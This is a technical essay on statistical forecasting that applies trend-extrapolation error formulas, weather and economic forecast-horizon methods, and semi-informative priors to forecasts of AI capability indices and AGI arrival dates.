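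$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The $t$ in the brackets is accumulated noise, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The $t^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated drift. An estimate that is slightly too high adds the same error in every period, whereas random shocks partly cancel. At short forecast horizons the noise dominates and the range widens roughly with the square root of time. The two terms are equal at $t = m$, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. After that, the drift error dominates and the range widens almost in proportion to time.

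The forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from the same $m$ changes, and she may get it too low. She allows for this by modelling the error using a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. With seven changes, an 80% range extends 1.44 standard errors either side of the centre, compared with 1.28 for a normal distribution.

The scores between the first and last cancel out of the formula for $\hat{\mu}$, so they help to estimate $K$ but not the drift. Only a longer history can reduce the drift part of the variance. Measuring more often doesn't, because if the forecaster switches from half-years to quarters, $m$ and $t$ both double while $K^2$ halves, and the drift part stays the same.

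This also makes the forecast sensitive to errors in the first and last scores. If the ECI's latest score of 167 is two points too high relative to the earlier ones, the forecast starts two points too high and its drift is too high by 0.29 points per half-year. After five years, the centre of the forecast is almost five points too high. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader at the end of March 2025, a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, so an error of two points is quite possible.

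### What happened when Farmer and Lafond tested the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which meant forecasting from a past year using only earlier costs, then comparing the forecasts with the actual later costs. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most were chemicals, but the set also included transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. They worked with the logarithm of cost, so that a constant percentage fall per year became a constant drift.

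Each hindcast used only the five most recent yearly changes. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. To compare technologies as different as milk and transistors, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated $K$ for its technology. Forecasts from neighbouring years share much of their data, so the researchers compared the results with simulated data sets that had the same overlaps.

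The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, in proportion to $t + t^2/m$. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. In their corrected model, part of each year's shock carries over into the next:

$$y_n - y_{n-1} = \mu + v_n + \theta v_{n-1}.$$

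Here $v_n$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the part that carries over. The random walk is the case $\theta = 0$. A value of 0.63 matched the observed errors at nearly all horizons, and the pooled errors then followed the Student t distribution closely. For long forecasts based on long records, it multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2} = 1.9,$$

which makes the range about 38% wider.

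Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected formula to solar panels, using 33 yearly price changes with an average fall of about 10%. They estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With $\theta = 0$, the same data give a chance of about 1%.

The value of 0.63 is less well supported than the rest of the result. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors it is used to explain. When they estimated $\theta$ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, too low to account for the errors. They concede that a single value for all technologies is probably wrong. A forecaster can take 0.63 as a measure of how much the simple formula understated the uncertainty, whatever the cause.

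The selection of technologies also favours the method a little. The hindcasts include only products that showed a significant fall in cost over their whole record, and a forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known which products those would be. Even so, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, although Farmer and Lafond had few series long enough to test this.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. Across the 53 technologies, a straight line relates the yearly noise to the yearly rate of improvement:

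$$K = 0.02 + 0.76 \times (\text{yearly fall in log cost}).$$

This line explains 87% of the variation in $K$. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect the relationship. They suggest it may arise because investors in technology face a trade-off between risk and return, or because fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. For AI, the relationship is a reason not to assume that rapid progress will also be steady.

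### Does it help to know the cause of progress?

Time does not itself lower costs, so a forecaster might hope to predict them better using a variable closer to the cause. For industrial products, the usual candidate is experience, measured by the total number of units ever produced. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time this total doubles.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 of the technologies. They gave the experience curve the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, but it did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

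Their error formula explains why. Let $X_i$ be the growth of cumulative production in year $i$, on a log scale, and let $\sigma$ be the noise that remains after accounting for production. Then

$$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2\left(t + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right).$$

If production grows at the same rate $r$ every year, the fraction becomes $(tr)^2/(mr^2)$, which simplifies to $t^2/m$, as before. Cumulative production did grow smoothly for most of the products, because adding up all past years evens out the good and bad ones. Using it in place of time therefore changed the forecasts little, and for solar panels the two methods gave nearly identical forecasts.

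An AI forecaster faces the same choice when deciding whether to relate capability to training compute or to time. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, she should expect little gain in accuracy from using it. She also has to forecast compute and include that uncertainty in her range. Relating capability to compute is more useful for conditional questions, such as when a milestone would be reached if compute grew half as fast. Lafond and colleagues recommend experience curves for policy questions on similar grounds, though they caution that nobody has firmly established that production causes costs to fall. Their sample comes from published studies of experience curves, so it probably favours products that fit such curves well.

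### The ECI forecast in numbers

The eight ECI scores give seven half-year changes: 0, 1.1, 9.7, 8.3, 5.1, 7.9 and 9.1. Their average, 5.9 points, is the estimated drift. Their standard deviation, calculated with $m-1$ in the denominator, is 3.9 points and is the estimate of $K$.

One year is two periods, so the centre of the forecast is 167 + 2 × 5.9, or 179. The standard error is

$$3.9 \times \sqrt{2 + \tfrac{2^2}{7}} = 6.3 \text{ points},$$

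and multiplying by 1.44 gives an 80% range of 179 ± 9. Five years is ten periods. The centre is 226, the standard error is 19.4 points, and the 80% range is 226 ± 28. The error in the drift makes up 22% of the variance after one year and 59% after five.

Applying Farmer and Lafond's correction with $\theta = 0.63$ widens these ranges to ± 11 and ± 37. The correction may not belong here. Some of the autocorrelation in their data may come from using yearly average costs, since averaging makes neighbouring values more alike, whereas the ECI frontier is a record on a given day. But the two slow half-years in the ECI data were consecutive, as they might be if the changes were autocorrelated. Seven changes are far too few to estimate $\theta$. A cautious forecaster could publish the wider ranges, or at least mention them.

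The formula was also built for costs, which can go up or down, so it allows for a fall in the record, which can't happen. For March 2027, the 80% range starts at 166.8, slightly below the score that GPT-6 Astra has already reached. This hardly matters at longer horizons, where the drift has lifted the whole range well above the current record.

### From a level to an arrival date

A reader may want to know when the ECI will reach 200 rather than what it will be in five years. For each date, the forecaster works out the chance that the best score is at least 200. If $T$ is the cumulative curve of the Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom,

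$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ periods}) = T\left(\frac{y_n + \hat{\mu}t - 200}{K\sqrt{t + t^2/m}}\right).$$

The median date is when the centre of the forecast reaches 200. The score has to rise by 33 points at 5.9 points per half-year, which takes about 2.8 years. The probability that the score has reached 200 is 10% after 1.7 years, when the top of the 80% range crosses 200, and 90% after 5.3 years, when the bottom crosses it. The median forecast is therefore June 2029, with an 80% range from spring 2028 to the end of 2031. Correcting for autocorrelation widens the range to 1.5–6.9 years.

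The range for the score is symmetrical, but the range for the date extends 1.1 years before the median and 2.5 years after it. This is because covering 33 points takes 3.7 half-years if the drift is three points above the estimate, but 11.4 if it is three points below. The score's range also widens with time, so its lower edge climbs slowly. A forecaster who writes "2029, plus or minus two years" therefore gives too much probability to early dates and too little to late ones. There is also about a 0.4% chance that the score never reaches 200, because the true drift might be zero or negative.

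These dates are approximate, because the formula gives the chance that the random walk is at or above 200 on a given date. A modeled score that passed 200 and then fell back to 198 would count as not having arrived, even though the real record would stay above 200. The formula therefore puts arrival slightly too late. If the drift and noise were known exactly and the score moved continuously, standard results for the first time a random walk reaches a level would put the median about six weeks earlier, which is small compared with a range of 3.6 years. The correction is larger when the drift is small relative to the noise, because the walk then crosses back and forth over the threshold more often.

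Real scores also jump when a developer releases a model, so the record may go from 196 to 204 in a day. A forecast to the nearest month would be more precise than these jumps allow.

### Choosing where the data begin

The forecast above used every score since GPT-4. Many forecasters would leave out the early scores because they think AI progress has since changed pace, and they have evidence for this. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead then changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

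The starting date has a large effect on the forecast:

| Data start | Changes used | Drift per half-year | $K$ | Score after five years | Years until 200: median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | 7 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 226 ± 28 | 2.8 (1.7 to 5.3) |
| Sep 2023 | 6 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 236 ± 25 | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.9) |
| Mar 2024 | 5 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 247 ± 15 | 2.1 (1.7 to 2.6) |
| Sep 2024 | 4 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 243 ± 17 | 2.2 (1.7 to 2.9) |

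Going from seven changes to five shrinks the range from ± 28 to ± 15, even though less data ought to widen it. The drift term at five years rises from 14.3 to 20, but the estimate of $K$ falls by more than half. The two changes that drop out, 0 and 1.1, were from the slow period under GPT-4 and accounted for more than 60% of the squared variation in the full set.

The narrower range depends on no such slow period happening again. If one did, the forecaster who started in March 2024 would be badly surprised, because she gives only about a 5% chance to a score of 226 or less after five years. For someone who started a year earlier, 226 is the central forecast. The Student t distribution allows for the risk of underestimating $K$ from five changes chosen without looking at the data, but not for a forecaster who looked at the data and then cut off the part that didn't fit.

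Farmer and Lafond's results give another reason to doubt the narrow range. Transistors were the steadiest of the five fastest-improving technologies in their sample, with yearly noise about half the yearly drift. In yearly steps, the ECI's ratio of noise to drift is about a half when measured from March 2023 and about a sixth when measured from March 2024. The shorter window implies that AI progress is about three times as steady as progress in transistors. This could be true, but five half-years of data are little evidence for it.

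Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the longest window that enough of their series could support. Errors fell roughly as the formula predicts if drift and noise stay constant. This favours the longest available window as a default. But the result is an average over many technologies, and a forecaster with good reason to think her trend has changed need not follow this default. Epoch notes that the faster pace roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is a cause outside the scores themselves, but it may not amount to a lasting structural break.

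The ECI's record provides a small test. In September 2025, a forecaster using all five changes since March 2023 would have given an 80% range of 160 ± 11 for September 2026. Using only the last three changes, she would have given 165 ± 8. The actual score was 167. Both ranges contain it, and the midpoint from the shorter window was closer, but this is a single outcome from a period in which progress stayed fast.

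The early end of the range for 200 stays the same to within about a month whatever the starting date of the data, but the late end varies from 2.6 to 5.3 years. The choice of starting date therefore matters mainly to people who need to know how long it might take, rather than how soon to be ready. A published forecast should give its starting date and show at least one alternative.

### When the measure grows exponentially

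The choice of window matters far more for METR's task horizon, because METR fits an exponential trend and a small difference in the growth rate compounds. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling is an equal step, and the drift is the number of doublings per year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Over three years, the task horizon would double 5.6 times at the slower rate, growing about 48-fold, and 12.4 times at the faster rate, growing about 5,250-fold. The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of about 110.

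METR's January table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a task horizon of 320 minutes. Three years of growth at the slower rate would bring that to about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The faster rate would bring it to about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of work. Both rates come from the same release and differ only in where the trend line starts.

METR doesn't state an interval for the faster rate. For models since 2023, it gives a doubling time of 131 days with an interval from 107 to 161, and projections from the two ends of that interval differ 11-fold after three years. The interval comes from resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it mainly reflects how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks. It doesn't account for future shocks to progress, so a forecaster who turned it directly into a range for 2028 would leave out the noise that accumulates from them.

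The faster rate probably needs a small correction. In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing it lowered recent models' task horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. That makes the recent trend slightly less steep. The set of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty in any one estimate, often a factor of two in both directions. Because a factor of two is one doubling, an error of that size in the starting point moves every later date by the same three to six months, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast.

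The next result did little to show which rate was right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the slower rate implied a task horizon of about 7 hours and the faster one about 9. METR's estimate of 12 hours is above both, but its wide interval includes both.

Even people who favour the faster rate may not want to extend it for three years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues from the January update that progress has sped up, though it acknowledges that METR first estimated the faster trend from only six data points. It also expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. On that view, a forecast should use the recent rate for the next few doublings and a slower one after that.

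How much the difference between the two rates matters depends on the milestone. A task horizon of 160 hours is 4.9 doublings above that of Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Starting from that date, the faster rate reaches 160 hours in early 2027 and the slower one in mid-2028. If the milestone's deadline is the end of 2030, both central forecasts fall more than two years before it. But a forecaster asked for the task horizon at the end of 2028 would have to choose between the rates or give a range wide enough to include both results.

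## How weather and economic forecasters find the limit of useful forecasts

A fitted trend gives a range for any date, even one fifty years away, but the formula doesn't show when the forecast stops being useful. Meteorologists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and economists later took a similar approach. Both count a forecast as useful for as long as it is more accurate than a prediction based only on the variable's long-run record.

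### Why small errors grow, and why they stop growing

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imprecise and don't cover the whole atmosphere. For example, a model that starts with the wind over the Atlantic slightly too strong might place a storm slightly too far east a day later. The winds around that storm will then be wrong too, and they will push the next storm further off course. While errors are small, they grow roughly in proportion to their size, so they double at regular intervals. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic.

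Successive studies have found shorter doubling times for forecast errors. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) lists estimates of 5 days in 1966, 3 days in 1969 and about 2 days in 1982. A 2002 study found doubling times as short as 1.5 days for the Northern Hemisphere in winter.

Forecast error stops growing because the weather stays within limits. Two forecasts for Paris in July can drift apart only until they differ as much as two July days picked at random. If the variable has a long-run variance of $\sigma^2$, two independent random days have an expected squared difference of $2\sigma^2$, so the squared error of a single forecast levels off at that value. Always forecasting the long-run mean gives an expected squared error of only $\sigma^2$. A single forecast therefore becomes worse than the mean well before its error stops growing.

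A simple equation describes both the doubling and the levelling off. If $E$ is the typical size of the error and $E_{\max}$ its final level,

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE\left(1 - \frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right),$$

where $a$ is $\ln 2$ divided by the doubling time. Suppose the doubling time is two days and the starting error is 5% of its final level:

| Day | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
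| Error as a share of its final level | 5% | 17% | 46% | 70% | 87% | 95% |

The long-run mean has an error $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, as large as the single forecast's final error, so it becomes more accurate than the single forecast around day 11. Halving the forecast's starting error would delay this by about two days.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 why better instruments might not extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors in small features such as gusts and clouds double much faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to the larger scales. Suppose each halving of the starting error leaves only smaller features wrong, where errors double twice as fast. The first halving extends the forecast by two days, the next by one, and the one after that by half a day, so all possible improvements together add less than four days. In one of Lorenz's calculations, the limit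 was 16.8 days, however small the starting error.

### What the spread of an ensemble should mean

Since 1992, weather services have dealt with this uncertainty by running the model many times from slightly different starting states, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Buizza and Leutbecher studied the 51-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One member started from the best estimate of the atmosphere, and the other 50 started from that estimate with small changes added. The changes were based partly on patterns that grow quickly and partly on differences between repeated estimates of the same day. The centre also varied some of the model's calculations at random because the model is imperfect.

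The members drift apart as the forecast runs, and their standard deviation is the ensemble's spread. In a good ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, drawn from the same distribution as the others. Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, derives what this implies for the error. If the distribution has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $M$ members misses the distribution's true mean with variance $\sigma^2/M$, and the real weather differs from that mean with variance $\sigma^2$. The two are independent, so

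$$\text{expected squared error of the ensemble mean} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The forecaster estimates $\sigma^2$ from the members, with $M-1$ in the denominator, and compares the two sides over many forecasts. The error should be 1% larger than the spread for 51 members and 5% larger for ten. Someone who ignored this correction would think a perfect ten-member ensemble was slightly too narrow.

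The spread has to match the error only on average, so an ensemble with the same spread every day could pass the check without indicating which days are difficult to forecast. Leutbecher therefore recommends grouping forecasts by their spread as well. If the spread is informative, forecasts with a larger spread should have larger errors.

Rank histograms test the whole distribution instead of only its width. The forecaster sorts the ensemble's members from lowest to highest and notes where the outcome falls. Nine members leave ten slots, counting the two outside the range. The outcome should land in each slot 10% of the time, so a histogram of many outcomes should be flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, too many outcomes land in the outer slots and the histogram is U-shaped. If the distributions are normal and the ensemble's spread is half as large as it should be, the outcome falls outside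 all nine members nearly half the time instead of 20%. A histogram that slopes to one side usually means that the forecasts are biased.

Real ensembles often fail these checks. In a comparison from May and June 2002 that Leutbecher describes, the Canadian, American and European ensembles were all too wide in the first days of the forecast and too narrow later.

The quick way to correct an ensemble with too little spread is statistical. If past forecasts had a spread of 2 degrees and an error of 3, the forecaster removes any bias and then moves each member 1.5 times as far from the ensemble mean. This corrects the average spread but adds no information about which days are hard to forecast, and it works only as long as future errors resemble past ones.

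The slower way is to find the missing source of uncertainty. ECMWF revised its model's physics so that the ensemble members moved apart more readily on their own, so it could make the initial changes 30% smaller. The ensemble was then no longer too wide at the start, and outside the tropics its spread matched the error much better. But adding uncertainty in the wrong place can do damage. An earlier version of ECMWF's random changes to the physics improved the probability forecasts overall but made very heavy rain in the tropics about three times as frequent as in the unperturbed model.

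### The forecast skill horizon

Once an ensemble gives reasonable probabilities, forecasters can measure its limit against a baseline. Meteorologists use climatology, the distribution of past weather for the same place and time of year. Buizza and Leutbecher define the forecast skill horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble stops being more skilful than climatology.

They took 107 ECMWF forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each running for 32 days. To remove the model's bias, they used 500 forecasts that ECMWF had made retrospectively for the same weeks of the previous 20 years. They built a second ensemble, the climatology, from 100 sequences of real weather from those weeks and years. They scored both ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and averaged the scores over large areas. The horizon is the first day on which the forecast ensemble's advantage over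 the climatology is no longer statistically significant at the 99% level, after allowing for the similarity between forecasts that start a few days apart.

For local values at a single moment, they put the horizon at 16 to 23 days. Individual results vary more than that, from 15.5 days for the west–east wind 1.5 kilometres up in the Southern Hemisphere to 28 days for temperature near the top of the weather layer in the Northern Hemisphere. The horizon is longer for averages. A table in Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), *Living with the butterfly effect*, gives these horizons in days for temperature 1.5 kilometres up:

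| Smallest features kept | Averaged over | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 km | 40 minutes | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| 170 km | 2 days | 25 | 18 | 26 |
| 170 km | 8 days | over 28 | 25 | over 28 |
| 3,000 km | 40 minutes | over 32 | 23 | 26.5 |
| 3,000 km | 8 days | over 28 | over 28 | over 28 |

"Over" means that the ensemble was still ahead when the forecasts ended. Across all the variables, each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Part of this gain comes from how the averages are dated, because an eight-day average centred on day 20 includes days 16 to 19, which are easier to forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher checked for this and found that averaging also brings a real improvement.

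Averaging helps because the small, fast features cancel out and leave the large, slow ones, some of which can be forecast long after the details of the weather have been lost. Buizza and colleagues report that in 2013 ECMWF could forecast the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels slowly eastward, about 27 days ahead. Sea temperatures linked to El Niño can be predicted months ahead, while very detailed forecasts of surface weather are useful for less than ten days. A claim such as "weather is predictable for two weeks" is therefore too vague to be right or wrong unless it specifies at least a variable, an area and an averaging period.

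The horizon also depends on how the forecasts were made and tested. Without the bias correction, the horizon for local temperature in the tropics fell from 22 days to 12.5. For eight-day averages there, it fell from more than 28 days to 6.5, presumably because averaging removes random errors but leaves the bias. A larger sample of forecasts also tends to give a longer horizon, even if the forecasts are no better, because a small advantage over climatology takes many forecasts to detect. When Buizza and Leutbecher used only 28 forecasts spread over the year, the horizon for air pressure patterns in the Southern Hemisphere was 16.5 days instead of 19.

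At the horizon, the advantage is close to zero, and Buizza and Leutbecher accept that few users could benefit from it. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs a much larger advantage, so forecasts stop being useful to them at a shorter lead time.

A subtler problem is that the climate is warming, so a baseline drawn from the past 20 years of weather is slightly too cold for this year. An ensemble that gets the warming right would beat that baseline however far ahead it forecast, even if it had no information about this year's weather. Buizza and Leutbecher point out that this could make the measured horizon much longer, and suggest centring the baseline period on the year of the forecast when testing over many past years. This would separate the skill that comes from the trend from the skill that comes from the current state of the weather.

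### Content horizons in economics

Economists face the same question with much less data. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, replace climatology with the unconditional mean, the long-run average of a series regardless of its recent values. They define the content of a forecast made $s$ periods ahead as

$$C(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the forecast}}{\text{mean squared error of the unconditional mean}}.$$

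This is a skill score with the long-run mean as its baseline. The content horizon is the point beyond which $C(s)$ is zero or less. Galbraith and Tkacz also report stricter versions, such as the point beyond which content is below 5%.

The definition works only for a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations over time stay constant. The simplest example is a series in which each period keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the last period's distance from the mean and adds a new random shock. The best forecast for $s$ periods ahead keeps $\varphi^s$ of the current distance, and its content is

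$$C(s) = \varphi^{2s}.$$

*How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) uses an estimate of 0.42 for $\varphi$ for quarterly growth in US output between 1996 and 2016. Content is then 18% one quarter ahead and 3% two quarters ahead, so the 5% horizon is one quarter. If $\varphi$ were 0.9, the 5% horizon would be 14 quarters. In theory the content never quite reaches zero in either case, but the forecaster has to estimate $\varphi$, and beyond some point the error from this outweighs the little information that remains.

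Galbraith and Tkacz estimated how far ahead forecasts stay useful for 19 American and Canadian economic series, using data from 1969 to early 2004. They tried simple models that use only a series' own past, models that draw on up to 229 other series, and combinations of the two. Output growth was difficult to forecast beyond the shortest horizons with any of these methods. Inflation forecasts still had measurable content at 36 months, the longest horizon they tried.

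These results depend heavily on how the economist expresses the variable. Annual inflation has more content than monthly inflation, because annual rates in neighbouring months share eleven of their twelve months. An economist who thought inflation wasn't stationary would forecast its changes instead, and Galbraith and Tkacz say the horizon would then be very short. They also warn that a shift in the mean can make the horizon look too long. If inflation averaged 8% in one decade and 2% in the next, it would stay above its overall mean for ten years and below it for the next ten, which would look like persistence in a model.

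Galbraith and Tkacz also looked at about 80 published forecasting studies. For output growth, the typical study included forecasts beyond the content horizon. Such forecasts can be reasonable, since people sometimes need a number for a distant date, but the best number is then close to the long-run mean. Galbraith and Tkacz suggest that forecasters state when a forecast is beyond the horizon, just as a meteorologist asked about a day next year would give the historical average for that date.

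An estimated content horizon may be due to chance, so Breitung and Knüppel developed formal tests. Their null hypothesis is that the forecast's expected squared error is at least as large as the variance of the variable being forecast. They test this one period ahead, then two, and so on, until they can no longer reject it. The estimated limit is the last horizon at which they rejected it.

The usual test for comparing two forecasts works badly for checking whether a forecast beats the mean. If a forecast contains no information, a sensible model forecasts roughly the mean, so the test compares two nearly identical forecasts and its standard critical values are wrong. Breitung and Knüppel correct these values, but they trust another approach more in small samples. They regress the outcomes on the forecasts and test whether the slope is positive, since useful forecasts should tend to be higher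 when outcomes are higher.

Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to the average forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area. The forecasts reach up to six quarters ahead, but for the main economic variables they contained little information beyond two to four quarters. For output growth, the limit was two quarters on average.

Even the better test needs a long record. In one simulation, forecasts were informative for exactly one period ahead. With 50 forecasts to evaluate, the regression test found the right limit 59% of the time, and 39% of the time it suggested that the forecasts were never informative. With 100 forecasts, it was right 79% of the time. Fifty quarterly forecasts take more than twelve years to collect, so the test may find that forecasts are uninformative only because the record is short.

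These tests use the mean over the evaluation period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The journal version, Breitung and Knüppel (2021), therefore adds a comparison with a mean that is updated as each new value arrives.

Neither version gives a sensible answer for the level of a series whose shocks last, such as a random walk. The variance of such a series keeps growing as the record gets longer, while the error of a forecast one year ahead stays about the same. Measured content then approaches 100% even for someone who only repeats the latest value. Breitung and Knüppel solve this by testing forecasts of the changes from one period to the next.

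### The forecastability profile

All these limits describe particular forecasting methods, and a better method might extend them. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, proposes measuring how much any method could achieve. Suppose one forecaster knows the true long-run distribution of a variable $Y$ and always states it. Her expected log score is the entropy $H(Y)$. Another forecaster has some information $I_t$ at time $t$ and states the true distribution given that information. His expected log score for $h$ periods ahead is the conditional entropy $H(Y_{t+h} \mid I_t)$. Forecastability is the difference:

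$$F(h; I_t) = H(Y_{t+h}) - H(Y_{t+h} \mid I_t).$$

This difference is the mutual information between the future value and what the forecaster knows, and it is the largest improvement over the long-run distribution that anyone can expect from that information. Plotting it against $h$ gives the forecastability profile. Catt calls the horizons at which it exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$ the informative horizon set. Catt leaves the choice of $\varepsilon$ to the user, who knows how large an improvement would be worth having.

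If all the variables are normally distributed, the measure follows directly from the content of the best possible forecast:

$$F(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - C(h)\right).$$

For US output growth with $\varphi = 0.42$, forecastability measured by mutual information is 0.097 one quarter ahead, 0.016 two quarters ahead and 0.003 three quarters ahead. Mutual information also captures relationships that squared errors miss, such as when recent values predict how variable the next one will be.

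A real forecaster doesn't know the true distribution, so her expected log score is worse than the conditional entropy. Catt attributes part of a poor score to limited information and the rest to the forecasting method. Only more or better information can reduce the first part, while a better model can remove the second. At a horizon with a forecastability of 0.003, even a complicated model can't improve on the long-run distribution by more than 0.003.

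Catt argues that a single cutoff can be misleading, because forecastability may fall and then rise again as the horizon lengthens. In his example, a monthly series with a yearly cycle is predictable one to four months ahead and eleven to thirteen months ahead, but not in between. This pattern can occur only if the forecaster ignores some of her data. In a stationary series, someone forecasting December in May has all the information that was available the previous December, and more, so she can forecast at least as well. If forecastability does dip, the forecaster has probably left useful data out of $I_t$, such as the values from a year earlier. Breitung and Knüppel's practice of stopping at the first failure is therefore sound in principle for a forecaster who uses the whole past.

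The proposed limits apply to the log score and to the information the forecaster has declared, so new information can raise them. They also assume that the entropies are finite. Catt acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is standard, and the paper does not test the idea on real data. Mutual information is hard to estimate when the record is short or the forecaster uses many variables, and in those cases he trusts the general shape of the profile more than the exact point where it crosses a threshold.

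The series must also be stationary for the profile to depend only on the forecast horizon. Otherwise each forecast date has its own profile. Each date gives only one outcome per horizon, which is too little to estimate mutual information unless the forecaster assumes that other dates were similar.

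## Whether those limits apply to progress that follows a trend

Weather and economic growth both return to a stable average, so meteorologists and economists can say a forecast has stopped being useful when it is no more accurate than predicting that average. AI capability has no stable average to serve as this baseline. The eight ECI scores from March 2023 to September 2026 have a mean of 142, which would be a poor forecast of the best score in 2031 because the record is already 167 and can only rise.

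If a forecaster still used the mean of past scores as her baseline, almost any forecast would beat it. If the best score in September 2031 is 226, that mean will be off by 84 points and a wild guess of 190 by only 36. The advantage over the baseline would grow with every extra year, so she would never reach a forecast skill horizon. A warming climate causes a mild form of this problem in weather forecasting, but in AI the trend makes up nearly all of the signal.

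The meteorological limit depends on a long-run distribution and on forecast errors that eventually level off. AI capability that follows a trend has no long-run distribution, and errors around the trend can grow without bound, so the limit is undefined here. A forecaster who wants a limit has to choose another baseline or forecast something other than the level of capability.

### Baselines that can replace climatology

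The simplest substitute is a forecast of no change. If $\mu$ is the true drift per period, $K$ the size of the shocks and $m$ the number of past changes, the expected squared errors after $t$ periods are

$$\text{no change: } K^2t + \mu^2t^2, \qquad \text{trend: } K^2t + \frac{K^2}{m}t^2.$$

The accumulated noise, $K^2t$, is the same for both forecasts, so the trend forecast is better whenever $\mu^2$ is greater than $K^2/m$. This condition does not depend on $t$, so a trend forecast beats a forecast of no change either at every horizon or at none.

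For the ECI, $\mu^2$ is about 34.6 (if the true drift equals the estimate) and $K^2/m$ is about 2.2. The skill of the trend forecast relative to a no-change forecast is 0.77 after one year and 0.90 after five, and it approaches 0.94 as the horizon lengthens. These figures alone make the five-year forecast look better than the one-year forecast, although its typical error is three times as large.

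Continuing the old trend is a much harder baseline to beat. It tests whatever the forecaster adds to the trend, such as a belief that progress is speeding up. The forecaster who used only the last three half-year changes in September 2025 would have missed the ECI score for September 2026 by 1.6 points. Her skill, measured by absolute error, depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Its forecast | Its error | Her skill |
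|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past scores | 135.0 | 32.0 | 0.95 |
| No change | 150.0 | 17.0 | 0.91 |
| Trend over the full record | 159.7 | 7.3 | 0.78 |

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's ability, but it shows how much credit she could claim just for knowing that scores go up.

Neither baseline works for a milestone without a numerical scale, such as AGI. For that case, Davidson (2021) built a deliberately vague distribution of arrival dates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

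Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After $n$ failures in a row, the rule gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

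Davidson therefore makes the probability of success on the first trial an input. If it is $1/X$, his preferred version gives a chance of $1/(X+n)$ for the next year after $n$ failures. Multiplying the chances of failure over $k$ further years gives

$$P(\text{arrival within } k \text{ years}) = \frac{k}{X+n+k-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $X = 2$. Davidson looked at how long ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures had taken, and chose values of $X$ between 100 and 1,000. With $X = 300$, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

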